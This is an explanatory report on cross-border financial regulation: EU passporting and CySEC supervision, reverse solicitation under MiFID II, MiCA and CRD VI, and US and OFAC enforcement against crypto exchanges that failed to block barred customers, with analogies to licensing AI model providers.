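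ESMA recommended that CySEC add about 30 to 40 supervisors and adopt a tougher plan for high-risk firms, including removing licences where necessary. According to AGP Law's *ESMA Recommendations to CySEC*, ESMA had never before used its power to make recommendations to a national regulator in this way. Erazo (2022) reported in *CySEC Comments on Recent Peer Review Made by ESMA* that CySEC welcomed the review and said it had long recognised the risks.

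ESMA (2026) found that by July 2026 the six regulators had become better at checking firms' plans before licensing them and at using data on cross-border business. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA publishes follow-up report to the Peer Review* (2026), CySEC asked applicants more questions and answered other regulators much faster, but ESMA still wanted it to take more account of a firm's past record when choosing a penalty. ESMA also thought BaFin should examine higher-risk firms more actively.

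Cyprus was home to 78 of the 386 firms that served retail clients across EU and neighbouring EEA borders in 2023, more than any other country, according to ESMA data reported by FX News Group. The law firm CMS (2025), citing ESMA's next analysis, reported that the number of firms fell by 4% in 2024, while the number of clients rose by 32% and complaints by 46%. Complaints per client therefore rose by about 11%. These figures cover all the countries together, so they can't be used to compare Cypriot firms with the rest.

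### Is a passport only as strong as its weakest home regulator?

One argument against the passport is that it lets firms choose their regulator. If 26 regulators are strict and one is lenient, a broker can get its licence from the lenient one and sell in the other 26 countries. The lenient regulator's country gains fees and jobs, while most of the clients who lose money live elsewhere. The leniency may be unintentional, because a small country that attracts a large industry can have too few supervisors. CySEC's staffing suggests that this was a large part of the problem in Cyprus.

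The usual reply is that all EU brokers follow a common rulebook, whoever supervises them, and that host countries can act when the home regulator doesn't.

The binary options ban is good evidence that a common rulebook can work. It ended the authorised market across the EU, including in Cyprus, during roughly the same period in which ESMA judged CySEC's supervision inadequate. But a ban on a product is unusually easy to enforce. Anyone, including a competitor or a regulator in another country, can see from a broker's website whether it sells binary options. A rule that brokers must act in their clients' best interests is much harder to check from outside, because someone has to listen to the calls and read the files. Most of the serious failures ESMA described in Cyprus were similarly hard to detect from outside. A passport for AI models would raise the same problem wherever checking compliance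 required inspecting the developer.

Host regulators' powers have a similar weakness. A host can restrict a product for its own residents without waiting for the home regulator to fail, but it has to go through the Article 86 procedure to stop a broker's bad conduct. None of the four host regulators ESMA examined had used the Article 86 procedure during the two years under review. Two had no suitable case, and in the Dutch and German regulators' cases the home regulator or the firm acted first, at least initially.

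ESMA took this as a sign that cooperation was working, and that may be right. The threat of Article 86 could also have helped. But the four hosts didn't include Italy or Spain, two of the three main markets for Cypriot investment firms, so the review is weak evidence of how well Article 86 protected the clients most at risk.

I would therefore limit the weakest-regulator argument to rules that need close supervision.

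Even there, it overstates how many firms look for the most lenient home country. Luxembourg and Germany together had more cross-border firms than Cyprus in 2023, and ESMA's earlier concern about rapid growth in Malta had not materialised by 2026.

### The same dispute over crypto licences

The EU's crypto-asset regulation, MiCA, gives crypto firms a similar passport, and here too some host countries soon doubted the home regulators.

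In July 2025, ESMA published a peer review of how Malta's regulator had licensed one crypto firm. ESMA found that the regulator had adequate staff and expertise, but that it should have examined the application more thoroughly, because some material issues were still unresolved when it granted the licence. In Cyprus, by contrast, ESMA had found a severe shortage of staff.

In September 2025, the French regulator, the AMF, joined its Italian and Austrian counterparts in asking that ESMA supervise the largest crypto firms directly. The AMF's chair, Marie-Anne Barbat-Layani, told Reuters that France might refuse to accept a passport granted elsewhere, though she acknowledged that this would be legally complex and a bad signal for the single market. If host countries could reject any licence they distrusted, firms would again have to satisfy each country separately, which the passport was meant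 to avoid.

The European Commission went further in December 2025 and proposed that ESMA supervise all crypto service providers in the EU. The proposal needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments. Under central supervision, a crypto firm could no longer choose its supervisor by choosing where to register. ESMA would still need enough staff to inspect the firms and read their marketing in every language they used.

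## Reverse solicitation: when a foreign firm may serve a client who asks first

When CFD brokers moved retail clients to sister companies outside the EU, those companies could lawfully serve them only through reverse solicitation. A client whose broker had suggested the move would be unlikely to qualify, because the request has to be entirely the client's idea.

The exception exists because people are free to buy services abroad. Someone in Munich can fly to Singapore to open a bank account, and the exception lets them open one from home by email. *ESMA guidelines on reverse solicitation under MiCAR*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird, describes the exception as an expression of the freedom to provide requested services. Without it, a foreign firm might need a licence to serve a single local client who had approached the firm first.

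But if firms could rely on the exception freely, few would apply for a licence. A broker could advertise across Germany, sign up 50,000 clients and claim that each had got in touch first. ESMA, the EU's securities authority, called the exception for crypto firms very narrowly framed in its *Final Report on the guidelines on reverse solicitation* (2024) and warned against using it to get around the law.

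### The EU texts

For investment services, the exception is in Article 42 of MiFID II (reproduced in ESMA's online rulebook), the directive behind the brokers' passport. An EU country may require a non-EU firm to open a local branch before it serves retail clients or clients who have asked for professional status. The firm doesn't need the branch if the client starts the service "at its own exclusive initiative". It loses the exception if it solicits clients in the EU, directly or through someone acting for it.

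The exception became much more important at the end of 2020, when British firms lost their EU passports. Two weeks later, ESMA's *Reminder to firms of the MiFID II rules on ‘reverse solicitation’* (2021) warned about "questionable practices". Some firms had clients state, through a clause in the terms of business or a pop-up box with an "I agree" button, that every transaction was on their own initiative. ESMA reminded firms that they risked administrative or criminal proceedings if they provided services without authorisation.

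MiCA, the EU's crypto regulation, has a very similar exception in Article 61. The article adds that a firm cannot use a disclaimer to make a client it solicited count as unsolicited. It also required ESMA to write guidelines. ESMA's *Guidelines on situations in which a third-country firm is deemed to solicit* (2025) are much more detailed than the earlier texts and cover influencers, web addresses and push notifications. National regulators must make every effort to comply and must explain any refusal. ESMA's *Guidelines compliance table* (2025) lists the regulators that complied or intended to.

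The reverse solicitation rule for banking is in the sixth Capital Requirements Directive, or CRD VI (*Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council amending Directive 2013/36/EU*, 2024). A non-EU bank that wants to take deposits, lend or give guarantees in an EU country will need an authorised branch there, unless it works through an EU subsidiary or qualifies for an exemption. Reverse solicitation is one exemption, and others cover services to EU banks and to companies in the bank's own group.

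The branch requirement takes effect on 11 January 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox (2026). Contracts signed before 11 July 2026 are exempt, though a material change to a contract could end its exemption. Ireland adopted its version of the directive on 10 July 2026, without additions. France had issued its own in April, which gave reverse solicitation a basis in French statute, according to *CRD VI, final act*, a briefing by the law firm Gide.

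A foreign bank's branch authorised in France can't serve customers in other EU countries. A bank with borrowers in ten EU countries would therefore need a branch in each, an EU subsidiary or an exemption such as reverse solicitation, so the exemption is commercially valuable.

### Who made the first contact

According to ESMA's *Initiation at own initiative* (2018), regulators should assess case by case, for each service, whether the client took the initiative. In a related answer, ESMA wrote that "reverse solicitation should not be assumed" and that firms should keep records of who took the initiative. In Luxembourg, the burden of proof is on the foreign firm, according to guidance published by Editus, a local business directory. Gide explains that in France the bank has to document the client's initiative and show that it didn't solicit the business.

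This is feasible for large corporate loans. A company that wants to borrow €200 million typically appoints an arranger to approach banks on its behalf, and letters and board minutes show that each lender was approached at the company's request. Arthur Cox considers this a strong basis for the exception. But if the arranger instead commits to the whole loan and then looks, on its own behalf, for other banks to share it, the exception may not apply, even for the same borrower and loan.

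A retail client who types a broker's name into a search engine leaves much less of a record. The broker may know which page the client visited first, but not whether the client saw its advertisement on a bus the week before.

### What counts as solicitation

Almost any promotion can count as solicitation. ESMA lists phone calls, emails, banners, trade fairs, sponsorship and invitations to training courses, and says general brand advertising may also count. Purely educational material doesn't count unless it sends the audience to the firm's website or otherwise promotes its services.

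Some of the tests concern the firm's website. A ".fr" address suggests that the firm is targeting France, as does a ".com/fr" section or an effort to rank higher in French search results. A website in English is weak evidence of targeting, but another official EU language matters if it is "not customary in the sphere of international finance" and the firm has no other reason to use it. A Brazilian exchange could explain a website in Portuguese, for example, but would find it harder to explain one in Polish.

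Other people's promotion can also count against the firm. Displaying the firm's logo or linking to its website is a sign that an influencer is acting for the firm, and receiving any payment or other benefit is a strong sign. An independent review doesn't count against the firm, but ESMA accepts a review as independent only if the firm doesn't know about it and hasn't encouraged it. Read literally, this condition means a firm could lose the protection by coming across a favourable review of itself.

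A foreign firm's affiliates are a particular concern because they may already have EU clients. An EU-licensed company can't send its customers to an unlicensed firm abroad, even if both belong to the same group. This rule fits the CFD brokers' offshore transfers fairly closely, although those brokers came under the earlier MiFID II rules.

The rules are less clear on whether the promotion must have reached the client in question. Under ESMA's 2018 answer on MiFID II, the test is whether "the client or potential client has been subject to any solicitation". ESMA's crypto guidelines appear stricter. In one example, a foreign firm sponsors an international sports competition in which EU athletes take part. The sponsorship is legal, but it counts as soliciting in the EU, so the firm can't use the exception. Arthur Cox reads the banking rules more narrowly and warns mainly about marketing that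 "directly led" to the loan.

A firm with a worldwide advertising campaign could therefore lose the crypto exception for clients who never saw the campaign. ESMA suggests that the firm, as a precaution, stop accepting new EU clients or geoblock its service, including by keeping its app out of EU app stores.

### Why a signed disclaimer doesn't settle it

The disclaimer is poor evidence of how the client found the firm, because the firm writes it and a client who wants an account will usually accept it without much thought. ESMA took this position on MiFID II in 2018, and MiCA later made it part of the law for crypto.

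CRD VI has no equivalent sentence about disclaimers. Arthur Cox suggests that lenders record in the loan documents that the borrower approached them on its own initiative, for example through a formal statement by the borrower. On its own, such a statement isn't very different from the "I agree" box, but it is more credible when emails from the time support it.

### What the firm may offer afterwards

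When a client asks for one product, Article 42 bars the firm from using that request to market "new categories" of product, and MiCA has a similar rule for new types. On a plain reading, the firm could keep marketing products of the same kind indefinitely.

ESMA disagrees. In ESMA's *Third-country firms marketing directly* (2019), a client contacts a foreign firm to buy a share. The firm may suggest other shares from the same stock-exchange segment at that moment, but not a month later unless the client asks again. ESMA later used the same one-month example for crypto. The banking rule is more generous:

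| Law | Services covered | What the firm may offer without a new request |
|---|---|---|
| MiFID II, Article 42 | Investment services | Products of the same category, during the original transaction |
| MiCA, Article 61 | Crypto services | Products of the same type, in the context of the original transaction |
| CRD VI, Article 21c | Deposits, loans and guarantees | Services necessary for, or closely related to, the original one, even at a later date |

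The first two rows follow ESMA's interpretation, which a court could reject.

The categories are also narrow. ESMA's *Provision of investment services and activities by third country firms* (2018) separates company shares from shares in exchange-traded funds, and senior debt from subordinated debt. For crypto, ESMA separates liquid assets from illiquid ones, and tokens that use one technology from tokens that use another. A firm is likely to be soliciting if it answers a request for one service with a bundle of several, or if it sends a client a push notification two months after a trade to encourage more trading.

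### The American and British versions

The US exemption for unsolicited trades is narrow, because the SEC reads "solicitation" as any affirmative effort to bring in business, which would normally include a website. Under its 1998 statement, however, foreign brokers could keep their websites open to American readers if they posted a disclaimer and refused anyone they had reason to believe was a US person. But if an offer emphasised that investors could avoid US income tax, the SEC would consider it aimed at Americans despite any disclaimer.

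With the American disclaimer, a firm states that its offer isn't for Americans and then has to turn them away, whereas the European "I agree" box was meant to let the firm accept the client. Suppose a client in Texas and another in Munich each find a Singapore broker's website without any prompting. The broker may accept the client in Munich, but if it relies on the SEC's guidance for websites, it has to refuse the one in Texas.

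A foreign firm without a permanent place of business in the UK can deal with or advise UK clients if the business comes from a "legitimate approach". This includes approaches the firm did not solicit and those it solicited without breaking the UK's financial promotion rules.

Those rules, in section 21 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, forbid a business from inviting people to invest unless it is authorised, an authorised firm has approved the promotion, or an exemption applies. Exemptions exist for promotions to investment professionals and large companies. A New York broker can therefore phone a London fund manager to pitch for business and still rely on the exclusion. The same call to a retired teacher in Leeds would generally be a criminal offence.

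A client who invests after an unlawful promotion may also be able to cancel the contract and recover the money. This gives clients a reason to come forward with evidence the regulator might otherwise never find.

### How often firms use it, and why misuse is hard to prove

There are no reliable figures on how often firms use reverse solicitation. A firm that needs no licence doesn't have to file an application, so the host regulator may not know that the firm has local clients. For its *Report to the European Parliament, the Council and the European Commission* (2025), the European Banking Authority tried to measure how much banking EU financial firms obtained directly from abroad, but it had limited data and EU countries had no common definition of the services. It supplemented the data with what it called anecdotal evidence, and found no clear case for widening the exemptions.

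Practitioners' accounts give only a rough idea of how firms use reverse solicitation. The compliance consultancy ACA reported in 2021 that it had seen many non-EU firms use the MiFID II exception, "albeit conservatively". The law firm Arthur Cox expects reverse solicitation to be the most important exemption for foreign banks that lend to Irish companies. Vianelli and Appon (2025), who both work at the digital-asset company Laser Digital, are more sceptical. In *Reverse solicitation*, they describe firms that invoke the exception as a "silver bullet" for cheap market access, even though it is very narrow.

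Public enforcement is just as hard to measure. ESMA's 2021 statement described suspicious practices but named no firms and announced no penalties. In one of the clearest cases in traditional finance, Credit Suisse paid $196 million in 2014 and admitted that it had provided brokerage and investment advice to US clients without registering with the SEC. Its bankers had made about a hundred trips to the United States, where they met clients and solicited business. Some crypto exchanges that courted barred customers also left plenty of evidence.

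Without trips or internal emails, a regulator has much less evidence of solicitation. The firm holds most of the evidence and is in another country. The client wanted the service and may not complain until it loses money. Online advertisements disappear, and even a client who remembers one may not know whether it prompted the request. Putting the burden of proof on the firm helps only if the regulator can penalise the firm, for example through a local affiliate.

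CRD VI deals with part of this problem. Supervisors will be able to require banks and branches in their country to report on services that foreign companies in the same group provide to clients who asked first. This reporting won't cover foreign banks that have no EU affiliate.

Regulators can also look for indirect signs. ESMA suggests consumer surveys, tools that monitor advertising on social media, and searches for foreign firms with local phone numbers or web addresses. It also recommends exchanging information with the police and tax authorities. According to a practitioner article published by Chambers, an unusual concentration of EU IP addresses could trigger an investigation even without overt advertising. In 2019 guidance, Ireland's central bank treated a material number of Irish customers as a sign that a foreign bank was doing business in Ireland.

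Customer numbers are useful evidence of targeting but can mislead, because a service with 100 million users worldwide will have many in most countries even if it targets none of them. A sudden rise in sign-ups from one country just after an influencer there mentions the service would be more suspicious.

Another option is for the rule to cap how much local business a foreign firm may do. US law exempts some foreign investment advisers from registration if they have fewer than 15 clients and investors in the United States, manage less than $25 million for them, and don't present themselves to the US public as advisers. A regulator can check a number much more easily than it can find out why each client got in touch, but a cap this low would be little use to a mass-market service.

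### A developer who finds an API

Suppose Poland required AI providers to have a licence and copied MiCA's exception. (The EU's AI Act has no such exception.) A Canadian company has no Polish licence and doesn't offer its model in Poland. A developer in Kraków reads a comparison of models on a public forum, searches for the Canadian one, finds its English documentation and signs up for the API with a Polish payment card.

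The developer made the first contact, and the company's records should show this. They might show that a search led the developer to the website and that there were no earlier emails. The English documentation isn't aimed at Poland. The forum post is an independent review as long as the company didn't know about or encourage it, for instance by giving the reviewer free credits. Having the developer tick a box to confirm all this adds almost no evidence. The exception also covers a continuing relationship for the service the client requested, so the developer could probably keep using the model.

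The company may therefore serve the developer without a Polish licence, but it doesn't have to. Reverse solicitation removes only the host country's licence requirement. It doesn't override the company's own country list or any export control its home government imposes.

An exemption for clients who ask first would not make sense in a rule meant to keep a capability from dangerous users, since a laboratory that wants a model for military work would approach the provider first.

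**Local-language advertising.** Now suppose the company had been advertising in Polish, but the developer never saw an ad. Under ESMA's 2018 wording for MiFID II, the company could argue that it hadn't solicited this client. Under the stricter crypto guidelines, it would probably lose the exception for the whole country. Under either, it would have trouble proving that the developer hadn't seen an ad. A cautious company would block sign-ups from Poland.

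The language test is harder to apply to AI than to finance. ESMA counts a built-in translation tool as a possible sign of targeting, because a foreign broker has little reason to offer Polish unless it wants Polish clients. A general-purpose model may answer in Polish because its training data included the language. A regulator would learn more from the language a firm uses in its advertisements, price lists and customer support.

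**A local reseller.** Suppose instead that a software company in Warsaw recommended the model and earned a commission on each sign-up. The commission is strong evidence that the reseller was acting for the Canadian company, so the developer's request no longer counts as unprompted. The result could be the same without a commission if the two companies had an informal understanding.

If the reseller instead bought API access and sold it under its own name, it would be providing the service from within the EU and couldn't use the exception itself. PwC Legal says the same of crypto firms based in the EU, which can't use reverse solicitation to avoid authorisation. The Canadian company's position would depend on whether the reseller was acting on its behalf, and a contract permitting resale at a discount would suggest that it was.

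**An upgrade offer.** While the developer is signing up, the company may suggest a similar model. If the company offers a package that also includes an image generator and a coding agent, it is probably soliciting. An email a month later promoting a new version would also break the rule as ESMA reads it, even if the new version were the same type of model. The developer could still read about the new version elsewhere and ask for it.

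The outcome would be different under the banking rule. A new version of the same model is arguably "closely related" to the original service, so the company could offer it later. The case for offering a restricted cybersecurity tier would be weaker, because it gives the developer different capabilities and carries different risks.

AI companies also retire old models, whereas a crypto firm can't retire a token that a client has already bought. If the Canadian company withdraws the developer's model, it might move all its customers to the successor. The developer hasn't asked for anything new but would lose the service without the change. MiCA's wording doesn't make clear whether the exception would cover the successor. Under the banking rule, the company could argue that the successor was necessary for the service the developer originally requested. A country that wanted this kind of exception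 for AI would do better to copy the banking rule on later services than MiCA's.

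## Crypto exchanges and payment firms penalised for weak location blocks

A foreign firm that has no local licence and can't rely on reverse solicitation has to keep local customers out. Several of the largest crypto exchanges said they blocked Americans. US investigators later obtained the exchanges' internal messages, login records and customer files, which provide an unusually detailed record of how a location block can fail inside the company that runs it.

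The exchanges had a good reason to say they had no US customers. An exchange that does substantial business in the United States has to register with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that enforces US anti-money-laundering law. It also has to check who its customers are and report suspicious transactions. If it offers futures or similar products, it generally has to register with the derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), as well. An exchange could avoid these rules by excluding US customers, but it would lose their trading fees.

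### BitMEX: an IP check and an email address

BitMEX, a derivatives exchange registered in the Seychelles, told the public that it did no business with Americans. From about 2014 to 2020, it asked customers for only an email address. FinCEN found that BitMEX monitored IP addresses but could not adequately screen for customers using VPNs. In some cases, senior managers altered US customers' records to hide their location.

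In August 2021, BitMEX agreed to a court order imposing a $100 million civil penalty. According to the CFTC's *Release Number 8412-21*, payments under a parallel FinCEN settlement could offset up to half of this. BitMEX also had to hire an independent consultant to review its past activity. The law firm Willkie (2021) concluded from the order that foreign platforms should consider doing more than checking IP addresses, because customers can use VPNs.

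BitMEX's three founders pleaded guilty in 2022 and agreed to pay $10 million each, according to Baker McKenzie's *BitMEX Fined Additional $100 Million for Flouting U.S. Anti-Money Laundering Laws* (2025). The company pleaded guilty in July 2024, and a court fined it another $100 million in January 2025. That fine and the $130 million in earlier civil penalties counted in McDermott Will & Emery's *Making Sense of BitMEX's $100 Million AML Penalty* total $230 million.

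Ten weeks after the company was sentenced, President Trump pardoned it and its founders. The pardons covered the criminal convictions but not the civil settlements.

### Binance: a pop-up in place of a block

Binance opened in July 2017 and soon became the world's largest crypto exchange. According to the CFTC's *Consent Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2023), Binance did nothing to restrict American customers for about two years. In June 2019, it changed its terms of use to exclude them, and that September it claimed to have started blocking US IP addresses.

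Binance's block on US users was a pop-up window. Visitors with a US address could log in, deposit money and trade after clicking a button to certify that they were not US persons. The button closely resembled the "I agree" box that ESMA later warned investment firms about. Until January 2021, Binance accepted the certification even when its own records contradicted it, according to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2023).

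Most customers also didn't have to identify themselves. Anyone with an email address could trade, as long as they withdrew less than two bitcoin a day, an amount that was at times worth more than $130,000. By Binance's own count, it had four times as many US users without identity checks as with them.

Zhao, the founder and chief executive, received monthly reports on where the customers were. About 19.9% were in the United States in January 2020, and about 17.8% were still there in June 2020, a year after the ban.

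Binance depended on customers in its VIP programme, who brought in between two-thirds and three-quarters of trading revenue in 2019. A single American VIP accounted for 12% of all trading on the exchange in October 2020. According to FinCEN, managers held a series of meetings to plan how to keep American VIPs. Staff would privately ask those who had already submitted American documents for new ones from an offshore company, and would encourage those identified only by IP address to appear to be somewhere else. The plan started with the 22 most active customers, and by October 2020 Binance had a written policy for it.

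The messages are the strongest evidence that this was deliberate. In February 2020, the chief compliance officer wrote that "on the surface we cannot be seen to have US users". Later that year, a senior manager had the country code for American users changed from "U.S." to "UNKWN" in the internal database. The next month's report no longer listed the United States, but listed roughly the same proportion of users as unknown.

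It was sometimes hard to say which customers counted as American. One trading firm gave its country as the United States and submitted a US passport when it opened its Binance account in 2018. It later traded through a Cayman subsidiary, and then through a British Virgin Islands company whose ultimate owners were all US citizens. Binance kept the customer even though its written procedure by then barred any company at least 50% owned by people from a restricted country.

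Other Americans reached Binance through brokers, which could open any number of sub-accounts without extensive checks on the people using them. In November 2022, Binance had about 100 brokers. FinCEN examined roughly half and found six that were US firms, 16 with clear signs of serving US users, and 22 that appeared not to restrict US users. One trading firm with American affiliates had already changed its registration three times. When Binance's identity checks improved, it kept trading by moving to a broker's sub-account. An AI provider has the same problem with a reseller whose customers it can't see.

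In November 2023, Binance pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4.3 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution*. Binance admitted the facts in its plea, but neither admitted nor denied the rest of FinCEN's findings. FinCEN, the CFTC and the Treasury's sanctions office each announced a separate penalty. Adding these to the $4.3 billion would count much of the money twice, because the Justice Department alone agreed to credit about $1.8 billion towards the other settlements.

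Besides paying fines, Binance had to accept outside monitors, for three years under its plea agreement and for five years under a separate FinCEN requirement. FinCEN also required it to leave the United States completely. Zhao resigned, pleaded guilty and agreed to pay the CFTC $150 million, and prosecutors would credit a criminal fine against that amount, according to a court memorandum by the U.S. Department of Justice (2023). He served four months in prison in 2024, and Trump pardoned him in October 2025.

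### OKX and KuCoin

OKX, another exchange based in the Seychelles, had a stronger block, which stopped customers with US IP addresses from trading or depositing. But according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *OKX Pleads Guilty To Violating U.S. Anti-Money Laundering Laws*, OKX knew that customers could get round the block with a cheap VPN, and it let retail customers trade without identifying themselves until about November 2022.

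When identity checks became an obstacle, some OKX staff helped customers get around them. In April 2023, when OKX wasn't verifying customers' answers, an employee advised a prospective American customer to give a false nationality. The same employee was still asking another American about a "workaround" in January 2024.

From 2018 to early 2024, US customers made more than $1 trillion of transactions on OKX, and one institution alone accounted for more than $1 trillion. Because most of the volume came from this one customer, which OKX had courted, better VPN detection would have done little to stop it.

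OKX pleaded guilty in February 2025 to operating without registration, an offence it would have avoided by actually excluding Americans. It forfeited $420.3 million, paid a fine of about $84.4 million and agreed to keep an outside compliance consultant until February 2027. Its lawyer pointed out that the settlement included no money laundering charge, as reported in The Standard's *OKX to pay US$500m after guilty plea for crypto crime*.

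KuCoin did little to keep Americans out. It required no identifying information until July 2023, and its staff said so on social media to people who had identified themselves as American. Most of the evidence about what KuCoin knew comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment* (2024), whose claims are allegations. KuCoin recorded a "login region" for each customer and included it in automated emails. One customer received an email about his login from Bridgehampton, New York, and both founders received similar emails about their own logins from California.

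The indictment also describes an American customer, a regulatory lawyer, who threatened to report KuCoin in June 2022. KuCoin replied that the customer's IP address was in a restricted country and froze the account. The customer then opened another account from an American address. If the indictment is right, KuCoin could identify an American user when it chose to.

KuCoin's operating company pleaded guilty in January 2025, admitting that it had served about 1.5 million registered users in the United States. It agreed to pay $297.4 million and leave the US market for at least two years, according to the US Department of Justice's *Kucoin Pleads Guilty To Unlicensed Money Transmission Charge*. The two founders gave up their management roles and forfeited about $2.7 million each, and prosecutors deferred the charges against them.

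### Polymarket left the US market and came back

Polymarket, a New York-based company, runs markets where people bet on events such as elections. In January 2022, the CFTC ordered it to pay $1.4 million for offering these bets without registering, and to close the markets that broke the rules. Polymarket then restricted trading to people outside the United States, although Americans could still see the prices on its website.

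Some Americans kept trading on Polymarket through VPNs. In November 2024, FBI agents searched its chief executive's home while investigating whether the company had accepted bets from Americans. The Justice Department and the CFTC closed their investigations in July 2025 without charges. No trial or settlement therefore established how many Americans had traded or how much Polymarket knew, and the evidence is much weaker than for the exchanges that pleaded guilty.

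That same month, Polymarket announced it had bought QCEX, a small exchange with a CFTC licence, for $112 million. In November 2025, the CFTC approved changes that let Polymarket serve Americans through brokers, and the company began readmitting them soon afterwards.

Polymarket paid 80 times as much for QCEX as it had paid in the 2022 settlement. Some of the price was for technology and a clearing house, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the company valued legal access to American customers at far more than the penalty. A host country that offers a workable licence gives a foreign firm a reason to stop relying on customers who get past a block.

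### Sanctions and liability without intent

In the exchange cases, prosecutors relied heavily on what managers knew. US sanctions law is stricter, because the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) can impose a civil penalty on a company that serves someone in Iran even if the company didn't know the customer was there. This is called strict liability.

What a company knew still affects the size of its penalty. Under OFAC's guidelines, the starting figure depends on whether the conduct was egregious and whether the company reported it voluntarily. OFAC judged the conduct of BitGo, a wallet provider, non-egregious and started from $183,000. It judged Binance's conduct egregious, and Binance had not reported it voluntarily, so OFAC (2023) started from the legal maximum of $592 billion. Binance settled for $969 million, less than 0.2% of that.

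OFAC has reached similar settlements with many smaller firms. The figures below are rounded, and no court ruled on the "apparent violations" that the firms settled.

| Firm | Year | Apparent violations | Value of transactions | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitGo | 2020 | 183 | $9,000 | $99,000 |
| BitPay | 2021 | 2,102 | $129,000 | $507,000 |
| Bittrex | 2022 | 116,421 | $263 million | $24.3 million |
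| Kraken | 2022 | 826 | $1.7 million | $362,000 |
| Poloniex | 2023 | 65,942 | $15.3 million | $7.6 million |
| Binance | 2023 | 1,667,153 | $706 million | $969 million |
| ShapeShift | 2025 | 17,183 | $12.6 million | $750,000 |

BitGo paid a penalty of nearly eleven times the value of the transactions involved, while Kraken, which reported itself, paid about a fifth of the value of its own. The penalties were small for most of these companies, but strict liability gave them a reason to look for barred customers, because they could be penalised even if they didn't know about them.

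### Location data that firms held but didn't use

Most of these firms already had the information they needed to spot users in sanctioned countries. BitGo, for example, recorded its users' IP addresses to keep their accounts secure, but didn't use them to check for sanctioned countries.

BitPay processes crypto payments for shops. It screened the shops, its direct customers, but not the people buying from them. It processed payments from places such as Iran and Cuba even though it had information about some of the buyers, including addresses and later IP addresses. A company that provides an AI model through another company's product could easily make the same mistake.

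Kraken stopped people from opening an account while they were in a sanctioned country but didn't apply the same IP block to later transactions, so someone could open an account elsewhere and then trade from Iran. Poloniex introduced checks for new customers but left some existing customers' accounts open. Bittrex compared customers' names with lists of sanctioned people but for a time didn't check whether the customers were in a sanctioned country.

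Binance had phone numbers, identity documents and IP addresses showing that it had customers in Iran, Syria, North Korea and elsewhere. But its software matched buyers and sellers only by price and time. When the software paired an American with someone in Iran, Binance caused the American to break US sanctions law, which gave OFAC a claim against Binance even though it was a Cayman Islands company. OFAC said a company can't blame its algorithm for such matches.

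Binance also let customers trade if they passed only one of its two location checks. A customer who logged in from a sanctioned country could still trade after submitting documents from a permitted one, and a customer who failed the document check could get back in by changing their apparent IP address. Binance would have caught many more of these customers if it had required them to pass both checks or had investigated when the results conflicted.

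Trades between Americans and people in sanctioned places made up less than 0.0028% of Binance's trading volume, but they amounted to about 1.7 million apparent sanctions violations. A share this small would hardly matter under a rule meant to protect investors.

Customer service staff at Exodus, which makes a crypto wallet, had advised some users in Iran to hide their location from the exchanges that worked with the wallet. In a 2025 settlement, Exodus paid $3.1 million for 254 apparent violations, or about $12,000 each, compared with about $115 each at Poloniex. The agencies count violations too differently from case to case for an exact comparison, but actively helping users hide their location was clearly expensive.

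### Companies owned by sanctioned people

OFAC's lists name people and companies, so a sanctioned person could avoid them by setting up a new company. OFAC's 50 percent rule is meant to prevent this. If one or more people whose assets are frozen own a total of at least 50% of a company, directly or indirectly, the company's assets are frozen too, even if it isn't listed.

The rule adds up the stakes of all sanctioned owners, even if they are unrelated. A company is covered if two of them own 25% each, but not if they own 24% each.

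OFAC doesn't multiply stakes along a chain of ownership. In the earlier example, a Chinese group owned 80% of a holding company that owned 60% of a customer, giving the group an indirect stake of 48%. If that group were sanctioned, the holding company would be covered because the group owns at least half of it. The customer would be covered too, because the holding company's whole 60% stake would count. Sanctions therefore extend down a chain of any length as long as each stake is at least 50%.

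The rule depends on ownership, not control. A sanctioned businessman could run a company as chief executive and own 49% of it while an ally owned the other 51%. The rule would not automatically cover the company, although OFAC warns firms to be careful with such companies and can add them to its sanctions list by name. A sudden sale that reduces a sanctioned owner's stake to just below 50% is an obvious reason for suspicion.

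A clear threshold is still practical because a bank can apply it to a shareholder register without judging who really makes the decisions. The result can't be more reliable than the register, though, and strict liability puts much of the risk of a bad register on the bank. AI companies that adopt ownership tests must also decide how to treat indirect stakes, combined stakes and control.

### Did evasion still pay?

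The court papers for three of the exchanges give enough information to roughly compare penalties with earnings. *OKX Pleads Guilty to Illegally Operating in the US* (Shome, 2025) reports that OKX's forfeiture consisted of the fees it had received from US clients.

| Exchange | Earned from US customers | Criminal penalty | Penalty as a multiple of earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binance | More than $1.6 billion in profit | $4.3 billion | About 2.7 |
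| KuCoin | At least $184.5 million in fees | $297.4 million | About 1.6 |
| OKX | About $420 million in fees | $504.7 million | About 1.2 |

The Binance figure compares the penalty with profit, while the others compare penalties with fees, so the real gap between them is probably smaller. The Binance penalty also covers sanctions offences, not just the failure to register.

A company deciding whether to break the rules would consider its chance of getting caught as well as the size of the penalty. If OKX had expected to pay 1.2 times its American earnings, serving Americans would have been profitable on average as long as the chance of a penalty was below about 83% (1 divided by 1.2). The threshold would have been 62% at KuCoin's multiple and 37% at Binance's. These figures leave out the costs of serving the customers, which would lower the thresholds for OKX and KuCoin (Binance's is already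 based on profit). They also leave out the benefit of having the money for years before paying, which would raise all three.

The comparison also leaves out effects that fines don't measure. American trading firms made Binance more attractive to other customers by making it easier for them to buy and sell. Zhao told his employees that it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission", and a company that becomes the largest exchange in the world this way may consider even $4.3 billion worth paying. But Zhao also lost his job and went to prison, which may deter chief executives more than a fine paid by the company. The pardons probably weaken this deterrent, especially for executives who expect one.

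OFAC estimated that Binance made at most a few hundred thousand dollars from the trades that broke sanctions. The sanctions settlement was thousands of times larger. No exchange that took the risk of such a penalty seriously would choose to serve customers in Iran, so Binance's managers must have thought a penalty unlikely or given little thought to these customers individually.

### What changed after enforcement

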